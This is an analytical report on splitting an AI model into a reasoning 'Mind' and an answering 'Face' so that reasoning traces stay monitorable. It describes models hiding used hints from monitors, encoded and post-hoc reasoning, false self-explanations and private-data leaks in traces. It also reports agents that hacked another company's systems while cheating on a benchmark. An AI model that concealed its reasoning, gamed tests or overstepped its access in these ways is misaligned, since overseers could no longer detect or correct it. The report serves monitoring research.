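A developer could avoid much of this by first training the Mind to write its own answers, rewarding only their correctness, and then training the Face on the finished Mind's traces. But the Mind would then never learn to write for its reader.

### The Mind and Face experiments

The first test, in the research note by lukemarks and colleagues, used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and a single-turn puzzle. The model read which objects set off a detector, worked out whether a new object would, and gave its answer with a short explanation. It lost reward whenever the word "detector" appeared in the answer. Under this penalty, a single model could stop using the word in its trace as well. With a separate Mind and Face, the word sometimes remained in the trace, but results varied so much between runs that the team claimed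 only "some positive evidence" for the technique. This version did not include reward targeting, so the Mind could still be rewarded for traces that led to answers that avoided the penalty.

The same note also reports a drop in success caused by the judge's penalty rather than by the use of a second model. In the terminal task described in the previous section, models succeeded 93.8% of the time with no penalty on their answers and 82.6% of the time under the penalty. Some of this 11-point gap may disappear with longer training, since the runs lasted 10,000 episodes and one that continued to 40,000 reached 87%.

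*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, the follow-up paper, comes closer to measuring the cost of separation. The team tested reward targeting and a second set of weights, separately and together, on three tasks. The training reward was the task score plus the penalty on the answer. To measure spillover, the team ran the same check on the trace but never trained on the result. The table shows the results with both methods in place, averaged over ten runs.

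| Task and model | What the penalty discouraged in the answer | Trace of an ordinary model under the penalty | Trace with a Face and reward targeting | Training reward with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal puzzles, Qwen3-8B | Mentioning the script that held the solution | Mentioned the script less often | No spillover | Stayed high |
| Factoring a derivative, Qwen-14B | Writing out the expanded derivative | Expanded derivative vanished | Most of it returned | Same as without them |
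| Questions with hints, Qwen3-4B | Mentioning the hint | Mentioned the hint much less often | Mentioned it about as often as with no penalty | Close to zero |

The terminal task provides the strongest evidence for using separate models. The team made the correct answer random, so the model could find it reliably only by reading the script. Ordinary models kept reading the script but mentioned it less and less in their traces, whether the penalty came from a search for the word "verifier" or from a judge model. With both measures in place, the traces stayed informative and the pair of models still earned a high reward.

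In the factoring task, the prompt included worked examples of the product rule, which lets a model factor a derivative without expanding it first, but the untrained model didn't use it. Penalizing the expanded form in the answer made it disappear from both answers and traces. A reader objected that writing out the expansion was itself the penalized behaviour, so nothing was concealed when a trace left it out. The team agreed that this is not obfuscation, and now describes the result as a large change in how the model reasons, caused by a penalty on the answer alone. The result is still useful for measuring what separation loses, because separation with reward targeting restored most of the missing working without reducing reward.

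In the third task, the correct option was again random, and the prompt revealed it in a remark such as a professor's supposed advice. A single model under the penalty learned to use the hint without mentioning it in the trace, which is full obfuscation. Separation and reward targeting together prevented this, but the training reward fell almost to nothing. Each measure alone also kept the hint visible to the monitor but lowered the reward.

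This loss should not be attributed entirely to the second set of weights, because reward targeting alone, which uses one model and no handoff, also lowered reward. The training reward also combines two scores, so the total does not show how much of the fall came from wrong answers and how much from answers that mentioned the hint. Wrong answers would mean that the pair had lost ability, while right answers that mentioned the hint would mean that the Face had not learned to leave out the hint, which more training might fix.

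The losses range from none visible to almost total, so averaging them would be meaningless. In the terminal and hint tasks, the model could hardly succeed without using the thing it had to avoid mentioning, which is a harsher conflict than most commercial work would create. The models are also far smaller than any a large developer would deploy. Still, the hint task shows that separating the models does not always preserve reward.

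### Answering from another model's trace

Several teams have given one model's reasoning trace to another without training either model for the handoff. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models write traces and four weaker ones answer from them. Given complete traces, the weaker models came within 0.17 percentage points of the stronger ones on AIME (a mathematics competition), 0.46 on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and 3.63 on ZebraLogic (logic puzzles whose answers have many parts). A rough check by the team suggested that formatting errors accounted for part of the ZebraLogic gap. On their own, the weaker models did far worse. The smallest solved 16% of the AIME problems, against 70% to 84% for the three stronger models.

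These gaps are small partly because a finished trace tends to contain the answer. Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten pieces, revealed them one after another, and had the second model answer after each one. On AIME, in 94.5% of the cases where the second model eventually answered correctly, it first did so at or after the point where the trace stated the solution, so it was mostly copying. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers came before that point, because the second model often had the knowledge to answer on its own.

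The second model succeeded earlier in the trace when the team let it continue the reasoning before answering. On AIME, 88% of its first successes came before the trace had stated the solution. Letting a struggling Face do the same would defeat the purpose of having a Face, because the additional reasoning would come from weights that the appearance score trains. A monitor would have to treat that reasoning with the same suspicion as a single model's trace.

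Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, avoided the copying problem by having another model delete stated answers from the traces. They then swapped traces among five models on 100 medical calculations. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model got 43% right. With its traces, a 7-billion-parameter model got 44%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model only 26%. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 questions, but the smallest model was plainly worse at answering from the traces. Accuracy also fell, from 43% to 24%, when the gpt-oss model had to answer from the smallest model's traces.

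A second model may also reach a different conclusion from the first. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, measured how often the two models gave the same answer, correct or not, across 28 pairs. Agreement averaged 96.6% on school arithmetic and 80.5% on commonsense questions. Mistral 7B accounts for much of the difference. As the answering model, it agreed on 33% of the commonsense questions, while five of the other six answering models agreed on about 90%. An average over many pairs is therefore a poor guide to what any one developer would lose.

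Aggarwal and colleagues also had the first model plant a logical error in its own trace and leave out the conclusion. Depending on the subject, the second models then got wrong 28% to 49% of the questions they had answered correctly unaided, so a developer can't count on the Face to catch the Mind's mistakes. About a quarter of the altered traces in a checked sample were incoherent, so confusion may have caused some of these errors.

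None of these second models was trained to read the first model's traces. Training can make a large difference, as it did in the cache-sharing experiments of Woo and colleagues, so these results probably overstate what a trained Face would lose on questions with short, checkable answers. They are weaker evidence about the rest of a Face's job, because none of these models had to write a long answer that would please a user.

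### Planners and editors

Coding tools are closer to everyday use. Aider is a program that lets language models edit the files of a software project. In Aider's *Separating code reasoning and editing* (2024), an "architect" model described how to solve a problem and an "editor" model turned the description into changes to the files. The developers split the work this way because OpenAI's first reasoning models were good at solving problems but often wrote their edits in the wrong format. On Aider's own benchmark at the time, the split raised o1-preview's score from 79.7% to 85.0% with either of two editors, and o1-mini's from 61.1% to 70.7% with GPT-4o as the editor.

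Single models also gained from working in two steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 77.4% to 80.5% when it edited from its own description, and GPT-4o rose from 71.4% to 75.2%. Comparing a two-step pair with a one-step single model would therefore overstate the benefit of using separate models. A fair baseline gives the single model two steps as well.

The advantage of splitting also seems to have shrunk as reasoning models improved. Aider (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 with Sonnet as its editor solved 64.0% of a harder set of programming problems, against 56.9% for R1 alone and 51.6% for Sonnet alone. But using Sonnet as an editor didn't improve o1's score, and other editors didn't seem to help either o1 or R1. A month later, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet took first place on its own with 64.9%, as Willison (2025) noted in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. The set has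 225 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, so the model solved two more than the pair. But it cost $36.83 to run, compared with $13.29 for the pair.

In the architect and editor setup, R1 wrote a trace and then an ordinary answer from it, and Sonnet saw only the answer. Giving Sonnet R1's raw trace instead is much closer to the arrangement between a Mind and a Face. Aider reported that this appeared to produce worse results than giving Sonnet the finished answer, but gave no figures. The comparison hints that the Mind's last step is useful, because a model that turns its own trace into a clean solution has already done some of the Face's work.

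Agents that operate computers are even closer in structure to a Mind and a Face. In *CODA* (2025), which is unrelated to *CoDA*, one model writes a thought at each step, and a second model turns the thought into an action such as a click. Both see the same history and screenshots, and the second also sees the thought. A Mind and a Face would divide the work this way if the Face wrote the commands. The designers used two models because a single model struggled to combine long-range planning with precise actions, so some developers may want two models for reasons other than monitoring.

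The actions may not follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that ordinary plan-then-act agents kept to the structure of their declared plans in only 22% to 45% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Special-purpose executors, each built for one type of plan, enforced the structure. Under separation, such drift would harm monitoring as well as performance. If the Face often departs from the trace, a monitor that reads the trace will be predicting the reasoning model's behaviour instead of the Face's.

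The next table shows how close each experiment comes to the real arrangement, in which a Face would read the full raw trace, be trained for the role, and write complete answers for users.

| Evidence | What the second model reads | Trained for the role? | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Full raw trace | No | A number, an option letter or a completed grid |
| Pal and colleagues | Full trace without stated answers | No | A calculated value or a one-line instruction |
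| Aggarwal and colleagues | Step-by-step solution with its answer | No | A number or an option letter |
| *CoT-X* | Shortened trace | No | An option letter |
| Aider's editors | Finished solution | No | Changes to program files |

### Testing a particular pair

A developer who wants to know what it would lose by separating reasoning from answers has to measure the loss on its own models. In the cleanest test, the reasoning model (the Mind) writes one trace for each question, and both it and the answering model (the Face) answer from that trace, so any difference in the answers comes from the model that wrote them. The Face also answers every question without a trace, which shows how well it does on its own.

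Take an invented example with 100 questions. The Mind gets 90 right, the Face with traces gets 84, and the Face alone gets 50. The traces have closed most of the distance between the unaided Face and the Mind:

$$\frac{84-50}{90-50}=0.85$$

The recovered share is 85%, and the loss at the handoff is 6 points. Suppose that the Face lost 8 questions that the Mind had got right and gained 2 that the Mind had got wrong. On the other 90 questions they were both right or both wrong, so only these 10 bear on which of them is better. If neither were, each of the 10 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would be

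$$2\times\frac{\binom{10}{0}+\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{2}}{2^{10}}=\frac{112}{1024}\approx 0.11$$

By the usual standard of 0.05, this result is too weak to establish a loss, but it does not rule one out either, because an approximate 95% interval runs from no loss to a loss of 12 points. With 200 questions and the same proportions, 16 lost and 4 gained, the p-value would fall to about 0.012. Somewhat more than 200 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of this size. The developer would need about 1,000 questions to show that any loss is negligible, in the sense of ruling out a loss of more than 2 points, if the two models are in fact equally good and disagree as often as they do here.

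The result for the Face alone needs checking before anyone uses it. In the experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B answered only 50 of 757 four-option science questions correctly without a trace, while guessing would have given about 189 correct answers. With traces, it corrected 95% of its errors. A score so far below chance suggests a problem with the answer format, and it makes the traces look more useful than they were.

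Repeating the test with the stated answers removed shows whether the Face can use the reasoning or only copy the conclusion. The developer should delete the answers after the Mind has finished, as Pal and colleagues did. *Planner and Executor* (2025) instead used a prompt telling the planning model not to reveal the answer, which is simpler but changes the reasoning being tested. It also sorted its pair's failures into planning and execution errors. Doing the same with the 8 lost questions would show the developer whether to improve the Mind's traces, the Face's training or the output format.

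Agents need a separate test on whole tasks, because small losses accumulate. If each of 50 handovers had an independent 1% chance of ruining the run, about 39% of runs would fail. A test on single questions could easily miss that 1% failure rate. Long answers to users also need their own test, in which people compare the Mind's and the Face's versions without knowing which model wrote each.

### When a loss is informative

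Some of this loss might be useful. If the Mind answers correctly but a capable reader of its trace can't, the trace may have left out reasoning that the answer depended on. A single model would have filled that gap from its internal results, and nobody would have noticed. On this argument, a drop in accuracy at the handoff is a warning that the monitor is also reading an incomplete trace.

There is some evidence that traces more useful to other models are also easier to monitor. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had small models try to finish problems from the opening parts of about 84,000 traces by 12 reasoning models. The more useful a model's traces were to these readers, the better weak monitors tended to be at verifying its work in mathematics and logic, though the relation was weaker for factual questions. More accurate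 models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate of the 12, gpt-oss-120b, came eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were both accurate and useful. If this pattern holds for complete traces, developers could expect larger losses from stronger Minds, and some of the loss would reflect a real decline in how much the traces reveal.

But a loss can have many other causes, including a Face that is too small, unfamiliar shorthand and a misplaced bracket in the output. Pal and colleagues saw a 17-point loss with their smallest model, but a larger model lost nothing with the same traces, so the smaller model's loss is not evidence against them. A loss suggests that a trace is missing reasoning only when the model reading the trace is strong enough to follow it.

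Finding no loss is even less reassuring. The handoff tests whether the trace is sufficient for the answer, but monitoring requires knowing how the Mind reached it. A trace that includes the Mind's conclusion will transfer perfectly, however much it conceals about that process. In the hint task, a trace that ended in the right option without mentioning the hint would have given the Face everything it needed but left the monitor with no evidence that the hint had played a part.

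Training the two models together also makes the loss harder to interpret, because it could disappear for either of two reasons. The Mind may learn to write fuller traces, or the two models may settle into a private shorthand that nobody else can follow. A model can also get better at reasoning without its traces becoming more useful to other models. Pal and colleagues trained two small models with reinforcement learning and gave their traces to five other models. With one model's traces, the five models' accuracy rose from 25% before that model was trained to 44% afterward. With the other model's traces, it stayed at about 30%, although that model's own accuracy had improved.

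To tell these cases apart, the developer can give the same traces, with the stated answers removed, to several strong models from other families that took no part in the training. If the Face succeeds where all of these outside models fail, the Mind and the Face may have developed a private shorthand. If the Mind succeeds where the Face and the outside models all fail, the trace has probably left something out. A person should read these traces first.

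## Handling harmful, private or unpleasant content in the trace

If a developer never trains the trace to be presentable, the model may write things there that the developer would not allow in an answer. The developer then has to decide who sees the raw trace, and in what form.

The best-documented case is gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company put no direct optimization pressure on these models' traces, so that other developers could monitor them and researchers could study them. It warns that the traces can therefore contain hallucinated content, including language that breaks OpenAI's usual safety policies, and tells developers to filter, moderate or summarize them before showing them to users.

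OpenAI gives no figure for how often gpt-oss writes such things. Several teams have counted them in other models, mostly open-weight ones, because companies rarely release the raw traces of closed models. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their experiments for this reason, and *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), a study of privacy in agents, left out GPT-5.4.

### What researchers have found in traces

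A trace can contain dangerous information even when the model refuses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help making a dangerous chemical. The model may go over facts it shouldn't reveal before it decides to refuse. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour inside traces, describes the opposite progression under jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training. The model drops an initial refusal, finds reasons to comply and breaks the task into steps, all before any harmful answer appears. A monitor could stop the model at that point, so it may be most useful to keep the text that is most awkward to display.

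Personal data gets into traces because models restate what they are thinking about. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models a user's profile and asked whether to share particular details in situations such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to write placeholders in the trace instead of real data. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces contained real data anyway, and at most about 5% contained a placeholder. The team labelled a sample of the leaks by hand, and about three-quarters of these repeated one fact, such as the user's age when the question was about age.

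Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested whether models would protect other people's data. Each model's instructions contained the records of three invented people and a rule that each person could see only their own. One of the three then tried to get another's data. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected data appeared in the trace but not in the answer. These rates come from deliberate attempts to extract data, so they would overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference.

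Longer reasoning traces tend to leak more private data. When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score of the models' answers improved by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces that used private data rose by about 12 points. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that leakage from OpenAI's o3 rose from almost nothing to 53% as the limit on its reasoning went from 138 to 1,035 tokens.

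Some teams have checked the trace and the answer separately for sensitive or unsafe content, which shows how much hiding the trace would help. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* looked for sensitive conclusions that agents had pieced together from several tools. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) and *Think in Safety* (2025) looked for unsafe content, the latter in models that reason about images.

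| What the researchers counted | Model | In the trace only | In the answer only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private conclusions | Four reasoning models | 11% | 10% | 71% |
| Unsafe content | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 17% | 8% | 63% |
| Unsafe content, image models | R1-Onevision | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| Unsafe content, image models | QVQ-Preview | 4% | 47% | 24% |

Hiding the trace helps only with the cases in the "trace only" column. In the first two rows, the user would usually have received the harmful or private content in the answer anyway. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise describes traces as less safe than answers and unsafe reasoning as the main cause of unsafe answers. The image models are an exception, because they often reasoned little about a harmful request and went straight to a harmful answer. A monitor that read only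 the trace would have missed those answers.

There is less evidence about false statements in traces. A trace includes guesses that the model later abandons, and a reader who stops halfway may mistake one for a conclusion. The gpt-oss model card reports that the larger model, without web access, gave false answers to questions about people 49% of the time. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for traces, but there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate.

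None of these studies counts offensive or distressed language separately. An insult or an expression of despair in a trace may do less harm than a dangerous instruction, but a company might be even more eager to hide it from customers.

### Traces that are hard to read

Untidy text is less of a problem for a monitor than for a user. Otroshi Shahreza found that most models reasoned in English, sometimes translating German, French or Italian records as they went, so a user may be unable to follow the trace of a conversation in their own language. A summarizer can address this problem.

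A summarizer can't handle a trace whose plain meaning isn't what produces the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. In encoded reasoning, the useful information is in a private code, such as a pattern of punctuation. In internalized reasoning, the text is filler and the model reasons in its activations. In post-hoc reasoning, the model has already chosen an answer and writes an argument for it. Summarizing any of these traces would produce a clear account of reasoning that never took place.

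Liu and colleagues propose inexpensive tests for all three. Each test changes the trace and measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. To see whether the trace is needed at all, they remove it. If *p* is the answer's probability with the trace and *p′* its probability without, the score is

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{\log p-\log p'}{-(\log p+\log p')}$$

Assumed probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of about 0.91, which means the answer depends heavily on the trace. If both are 0.9, the score is zero. Of the other two tests, one paraphrases the trace, which breaks a code that depends on exact wording, and the other replaces the trace with an irrelevant one of the same length. The team checked the tests on copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that it had trained to have each fault, so it is less certain how well the tests work on faults that arise without deliberate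 training. A developer using a Mind and a Face could run the same tests with the Face's probabilities.

### Show, filter, summarize or withhold

Showing the raw trace takes the least work and is best for users, who can find the step where a calculation went wrong or see that the model misread their request. It also exposes any harmful, private or unpleasant content in the trace, which gives the developer a reason to train the trace to comply with its usage policies.

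Filtering removes the objectionable parts of the trace and leaves most of it intact. Users can still check much of the reasoning, although a deletion may remove a step they need. The developer has to build filters for each kind of content and each language, and simple filters work poorly. A rule-based filter for personal data in *Safer Reasoning Traces* had a recall of about 0.41, so it missed more than half of the leaks. A language model would probably catch more but require more computation. Some disclosures contain nothing for a filter to match. When Otroshi Shahreza asked models yes-or-no questions about someone's diagnosis, their one-word answers revealed medical information.

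Filtering a trace before the model answers from it can make the answer less useful. Green and colleagues replaced the private data in finished traces with placeholders and then let the model answer. The model's privacy score rose by about 3 percentage points on average, but its usefulness, measured by how often it shared the details it should have, fell by about 8. A developer with a Mind and a Face could avoid this loss by giving the Face the original trace and filtering only the copy that users see.

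Training the Mind not to write private data would make filtering easier, and Otroshi Shahreza notes that protecting traces may require dedicated training of this kind. But a model trained to keep names out of its trace might also learn to leave out other information, and nobody knows how much.

Most large developers show users a summary of the reasoning trace. OpenAI has done so since o1, Anthropic uses a separate model to write the summary, and Google introduced "thought summaries" for its Gemini models in 2025. In Kokotajlo's sketch, the summarizer would also remove dangerous instructions and perhaps personal data. The main extra work is running and testing another model, which needs modest computing power. The summary is easier to read than the trace, but users can't verify individual steps, and it may omit the abandoned attempt that explains an error. It can also repeat private or false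 statements. Figures on how often commercial summarizers repeat such content or omit something important do not seem to be public.

Withholding the trace requires no filter or summarizer, though the developer still has to store traces securely if it wants to monitor them. Anthropic's newer models withhold the trace unless the customer asks for a summary. Users then see only the answer and, if they ask for one, the model's own explanation, which can be badly misleading. After planting reasons in traces, Hao and colleagues asked three models why they had left the expected item out of their lists. The models mentioned a plausible planted reason in 14% to 71% of cases, and a blatantly hostile one in only 1% to 18%. Otherwise, they usually invented another explanation.

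Hidden traces also leak. Green and colleagues found that models continued reasoning in their answers about 5.6% of the time, and one model did so 26% of the time. A simple instruction added to the prompt extracted private data from the trace in about a quarter of cases, beyond what a similar attack on the prompt revealed. Earlier traces in a conversation are also a risk. In one of Otroshi Shahreza's tests, the protected record remained only in an earlier trace, and the user asked what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss to remove old traces between turns.

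Even if nobody can extract a trace, it may reveal private information through its effect on the answer. Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether particular people had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning switched on, the model refused to answer for 75% of those who had one and 25% of those who did not. It had looked up the diagnosis in its trace before refusing. If half of the people have a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that a given person has one from 50% to 75%.

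### Open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can't make these choices for the people who run the model. Anyone who runs gpt-oss receives the whole trace, in a channel marked as not for users, and decides what to do with it. OpenAI acknowledges that some developers will need to add their own safeguards to match those in its hosted products, and that after release it can't add protections to a model or revoke access. The publisher can either train the trace to be presentable, at some risk to monitorability, or release it as it is with a warning, as OpenAI did.

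If a developer publishes both models, users could run the Mind without the Face. If the developer had taught only the Face to refuse dangerous requests, it would in effect be releasing a model with no safety training, and users could get harmful content from it without fine-tuning. The developer could also teach the Mind to refuse, but would have to do so without grading the trace. A single open model avoids this problem because the model that writes the trace also has to learn to refuse.

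### How summaries can bring the pressure back

The pressure that users' preferences can put on a trace through its summary is easy to write down. Suppose that users see two responses, each with an answer *y* and a summary *s*(*z*) of the trace, and choose the one they like better. If the developer uses this choice to train the Mind, the update is

$$\Delta\phi \propto R_{\text{pref}}\big(s(z),\,y\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(z \mid x)$$

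The trace affects the score through its summary, although no user has read the trace itself.

In an example with assumed figures, the Mind writes two kinds of trace that lead to the same answer. One includes a statement that the Mind did not check an important number, and the summary repeats it. Users choose that response 40% of the time and the other 60%, so training will favour the trace without the statement.

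The developer can't solve this problem by improving the summaries, because a more faithful summarizer makes it worse. A summarizer that always left out such admissions would remove the pressure, since users would have no reason to prefer either response, but the summary would lose most of its value.

Using separate weights for the Face doesn't solve it either, because the preference still affects the Mind's update. Reward targeting solves it if the developer uses these preferences to train only the Face and the summarizer. The developer could also collect ratings from people who see answers without summaries, though those ratings would be for a slightly different product from the one customers use.

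A weaker form of pressure could remain even with both measures. If the developer trains several versions of the Mind and releases the one users like best, it may be selecting for traces with pleasant summaries. Baker and colleagues describe a similar risk in training, where a developer that repairs only the faults its monitor finds may push the model towards cheats the monitor can't see. They had found no evidence of this when they wrote.

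### A Face that learns to conceal

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in online discussions of Kokotajlo's proposal. A Face trained to please people may learn to hide the Mind's reasoning. The developer would then have trained the pair as a whole to be deceptive. Nobody trains the Mind's trace to be deceptive, but if the Mind's reward depends on how much people like the answer, training favours reasoning that helps the Face deceive them. Demski worried that if the developer later discarded the Face and trained the Mind to behave well, some of this skill at deception would remain but no longer show in the trace.

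He also asked what the developer would do with evidence of deception. The developer has committed not to train against the trace, so it can't simply penalize the Mind for what the monitor finds. It could abandon the model, but large companies have strong financial reasons to do little about worrying results. Demski thought the arrangement made a good scientific experiment but not a sensible safety method for deployed systems. He said he had very low confidence in his view that companies should be discouraged from leaving the trace out of safety training.

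Part of this objection depends on how the developer trains the Mind. With reward targeting, the Mind gets no reward for helping the Face look good, so the incentive to plan deceptions for the Face mostly disappears. The incentive returns if the developer has only one rating that combines correctness and appeal. When another participant pointed out that training the Face need not change the Mind, Demski agreed that he had neglected the distinction.

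Demski also gave the main counterargument, which is that when the trace is honest and the answer is not, a monitor can detect the deception by comparing them. This won't catch every case, but he argued that a lie detector that works some of the time is better than none.

A single model may not leave this evidence. In the hint task described in the previous section, only the separated pair's trace still mentioned the hint, so a monitor of the single model would have had nothing to compare with its answer. But single models can also leave mismatches between trace and answer if the pressure on their answers hasn't reached their traces. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, models gave false explanations while the planted reason was still in the trace. Separation therefore helps only to the extent that it prevents pressure on answers from spilling over into traces.

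Most mismatches will also be innocent. An assistant that looks up a patient's record in its trace and then declines to reveal it has done what the hospital wants. Otroshi Shahreza counted trace-only leaks, which are mismatches of this kind, in up to 49% of replies. A monitor has to distinguish discretion from deception, which is harder than noticing that the trace and the answer differ. Reading the trace literally can also mislead. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that passages resembling deliberation about safety had very little influence on the final response. If a harmful answer follows such a passage, the Face may have overridden the Mind's caution, or the passage may never have influenced the answer.

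The evidence in the trace is useful only if there are staff to review the monitor's alarms. Suppose that a service gives a million answers a day, of which 100 conceal something serious, and that the monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 1,090 alarms a day, of which only 90, or one in twelve, would be real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 180 hours a day, or a full day's work for 23 people. These figures are assumed, and a single model with the same monitor would need similar staffing.

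A developer that does look into troubling traces has several options besides training against them. It can block the answer or repair whatever made cheating possible. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made such repairs after running a monitor during the training of a frontier model, which helped the team find and fix flaws in the training tasks. At least one large company has therefore acted on what it found in traces, though fixing a bug is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a release. Demski suggested keeping only the honest examples and training a new model on them. This would still put some optimization pressure on the new model's trace if the developer chose the examples by reading their traces and then trained on those traces.

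None of this answers his point about incentives. A visible mismatch makes deception easier to find, but nobody has to act on it. The same is true of a single model with an ungraded trace, so developers have reason to agree in advance who can stop a release with either arrangement.

### Which costs come from separation

Leaving the trace ungraded creates a need for filters, summaries and secure storage, even in the single-model baseline. A company that already pays for them would pay little more for them after adding a Face.

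Separation probably makes the content of the traces somewhat worse, though nobody has measured the difference. In a single model, training the answer may also clean up the trace. A separate Mind doesn't get this cleanup, which is good for the monitor but leaves more for a filter or summarizer to remove.

The Face also needs separate safety testing. It reads everything the Mind wrote, including dangerous details in reasoning that led to a refusal, and must be trained not to repeat them. A single model also has access to its reasoning when it answers, but its developer has to test only one set of weights. With two models, an update to either could change whether those details reach the user.

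However, a Face could reduce one kind of leak. Some of the leaks that Green and colleagues found happened because a model did not correctly separate its reasoning from its answer. A Face that writes only answers would avoid this error, although an attacker could still ask it to repeat the trace it has just read. A developer could run the team's extraction attack on a single model and on a separated pair to compare how much each leaks.

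## Why a developer might abandon the separation

A developer that adopts separation bears its costs again with every new model, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Competition may give the developer a reason to stop. Rivals can avoid these costs, and customers, who can't see the difference, have no reason to reward a company for using separation. Each company may then drop the second model, or never build one, even if all of them would be better off with one.

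*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, makes a similar argument about readable reasoning in general. It describes keeping reasoning readable as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if developers did so, but each developer may fear losing out to competitors that don't. No large developer seems to have announced that it uses separate weights, so for now the argument is mostly relevant to whether any will start using them.

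### A game between two developers

An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Two developers each decide whether to use separation. A developer that uses it loses 5, but both developers gain 3 as a result. The rival benefits because a serious incident at one company could bring distrust and regulation on both. The table shows what one developer gets, depending on what its rival does.

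| This developer's choice | Rival uses separation | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Use separation, at a cost of 5 | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Refuse | 3 | 0 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer is 2 points worse off if it uses separation. Both therefore refuse and get 0, although they would each get 1 if both used it, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the cost of separation falls to 2, each developer gets 4 when both use it. When only one does, that developer gets 1 and its rival still gets 3. Each developer is then 1 point better off using separation whatever its rival does, so both adopt it without an agreement.

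More generally, let *c* be the cost, *b* the benefit to the developer that pays it and *s* the benefit to its rival. A developer gains *b* − *c* by using separation, whatever the rival does. The benefit to the rival doesn't affect this choice at all, but it does affect whether the two would be better off acting together. The dilemma exists only when

$$b < c < b+s$$

In the example, the dilemma exists when separation costs between 3 and 6. Above 6, the two developers have no joint reason to use separation, though the public might still want them to. Below 3, the dilemma disappears because separation costs a developer less than the developer privately gains from it. A developer that wants separation to survive competition should therefore try to get the cost below that gain.

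### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for most designs because a second model usually adds expense, but how much it adds depends partly on the developer's own engineering. At list prices, an equal Face adds about 20% to the price of a typical request, although a small Face or a shared cache could bring this close to zero. The loss in answer quality is harder to predict.

An incident in July 2026 supports the claim that much of the benefit of monitoring goes to others. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Some of the benefit of catching them would have gone to Hugging Face.

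But OpenAI also had its own reasons to want better monitoring. In August, it announced that it was expanding its trace monitoring, which had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs. Nobody forced OpenAI to monitor these, which suggests it expected to benefit.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows that a leading developer can decline to make the sacrifices that monitorability requires. Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, a design that feeds information from a later layer of the network back to an earlier one, so the model computes for longer before it writes each token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 layers that runs through them twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory. Such a model can also do more of its reasoning without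 writing it down. In one independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a written chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model.

OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released the model despite a lot of criticism over this, so concern for reputation alone may not be enough to protect monitorability. An opinion column in Mint, *AI models that don't explain themselves*, accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of starting a more dangerous race for commercial advantage.

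OpenAI disputes that it has gone far in this direction. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in its current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the company was committed to keeping traces interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Using recurrent depth is a different choice from using one model or two, and a separate Face wouldn't undo its effects. Astra therefore supports the premise about rivals only by analogy.

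Customers can see most of the drawbacks of separation, such as higher prices, delays and worse answers, but not whether the hidden trace still reveals cheating. Even a customer who receives a summary of the trace can't easily check it. Asimov's Addendum notes in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* that third parties have few tools for comparing summaries with the real trace.

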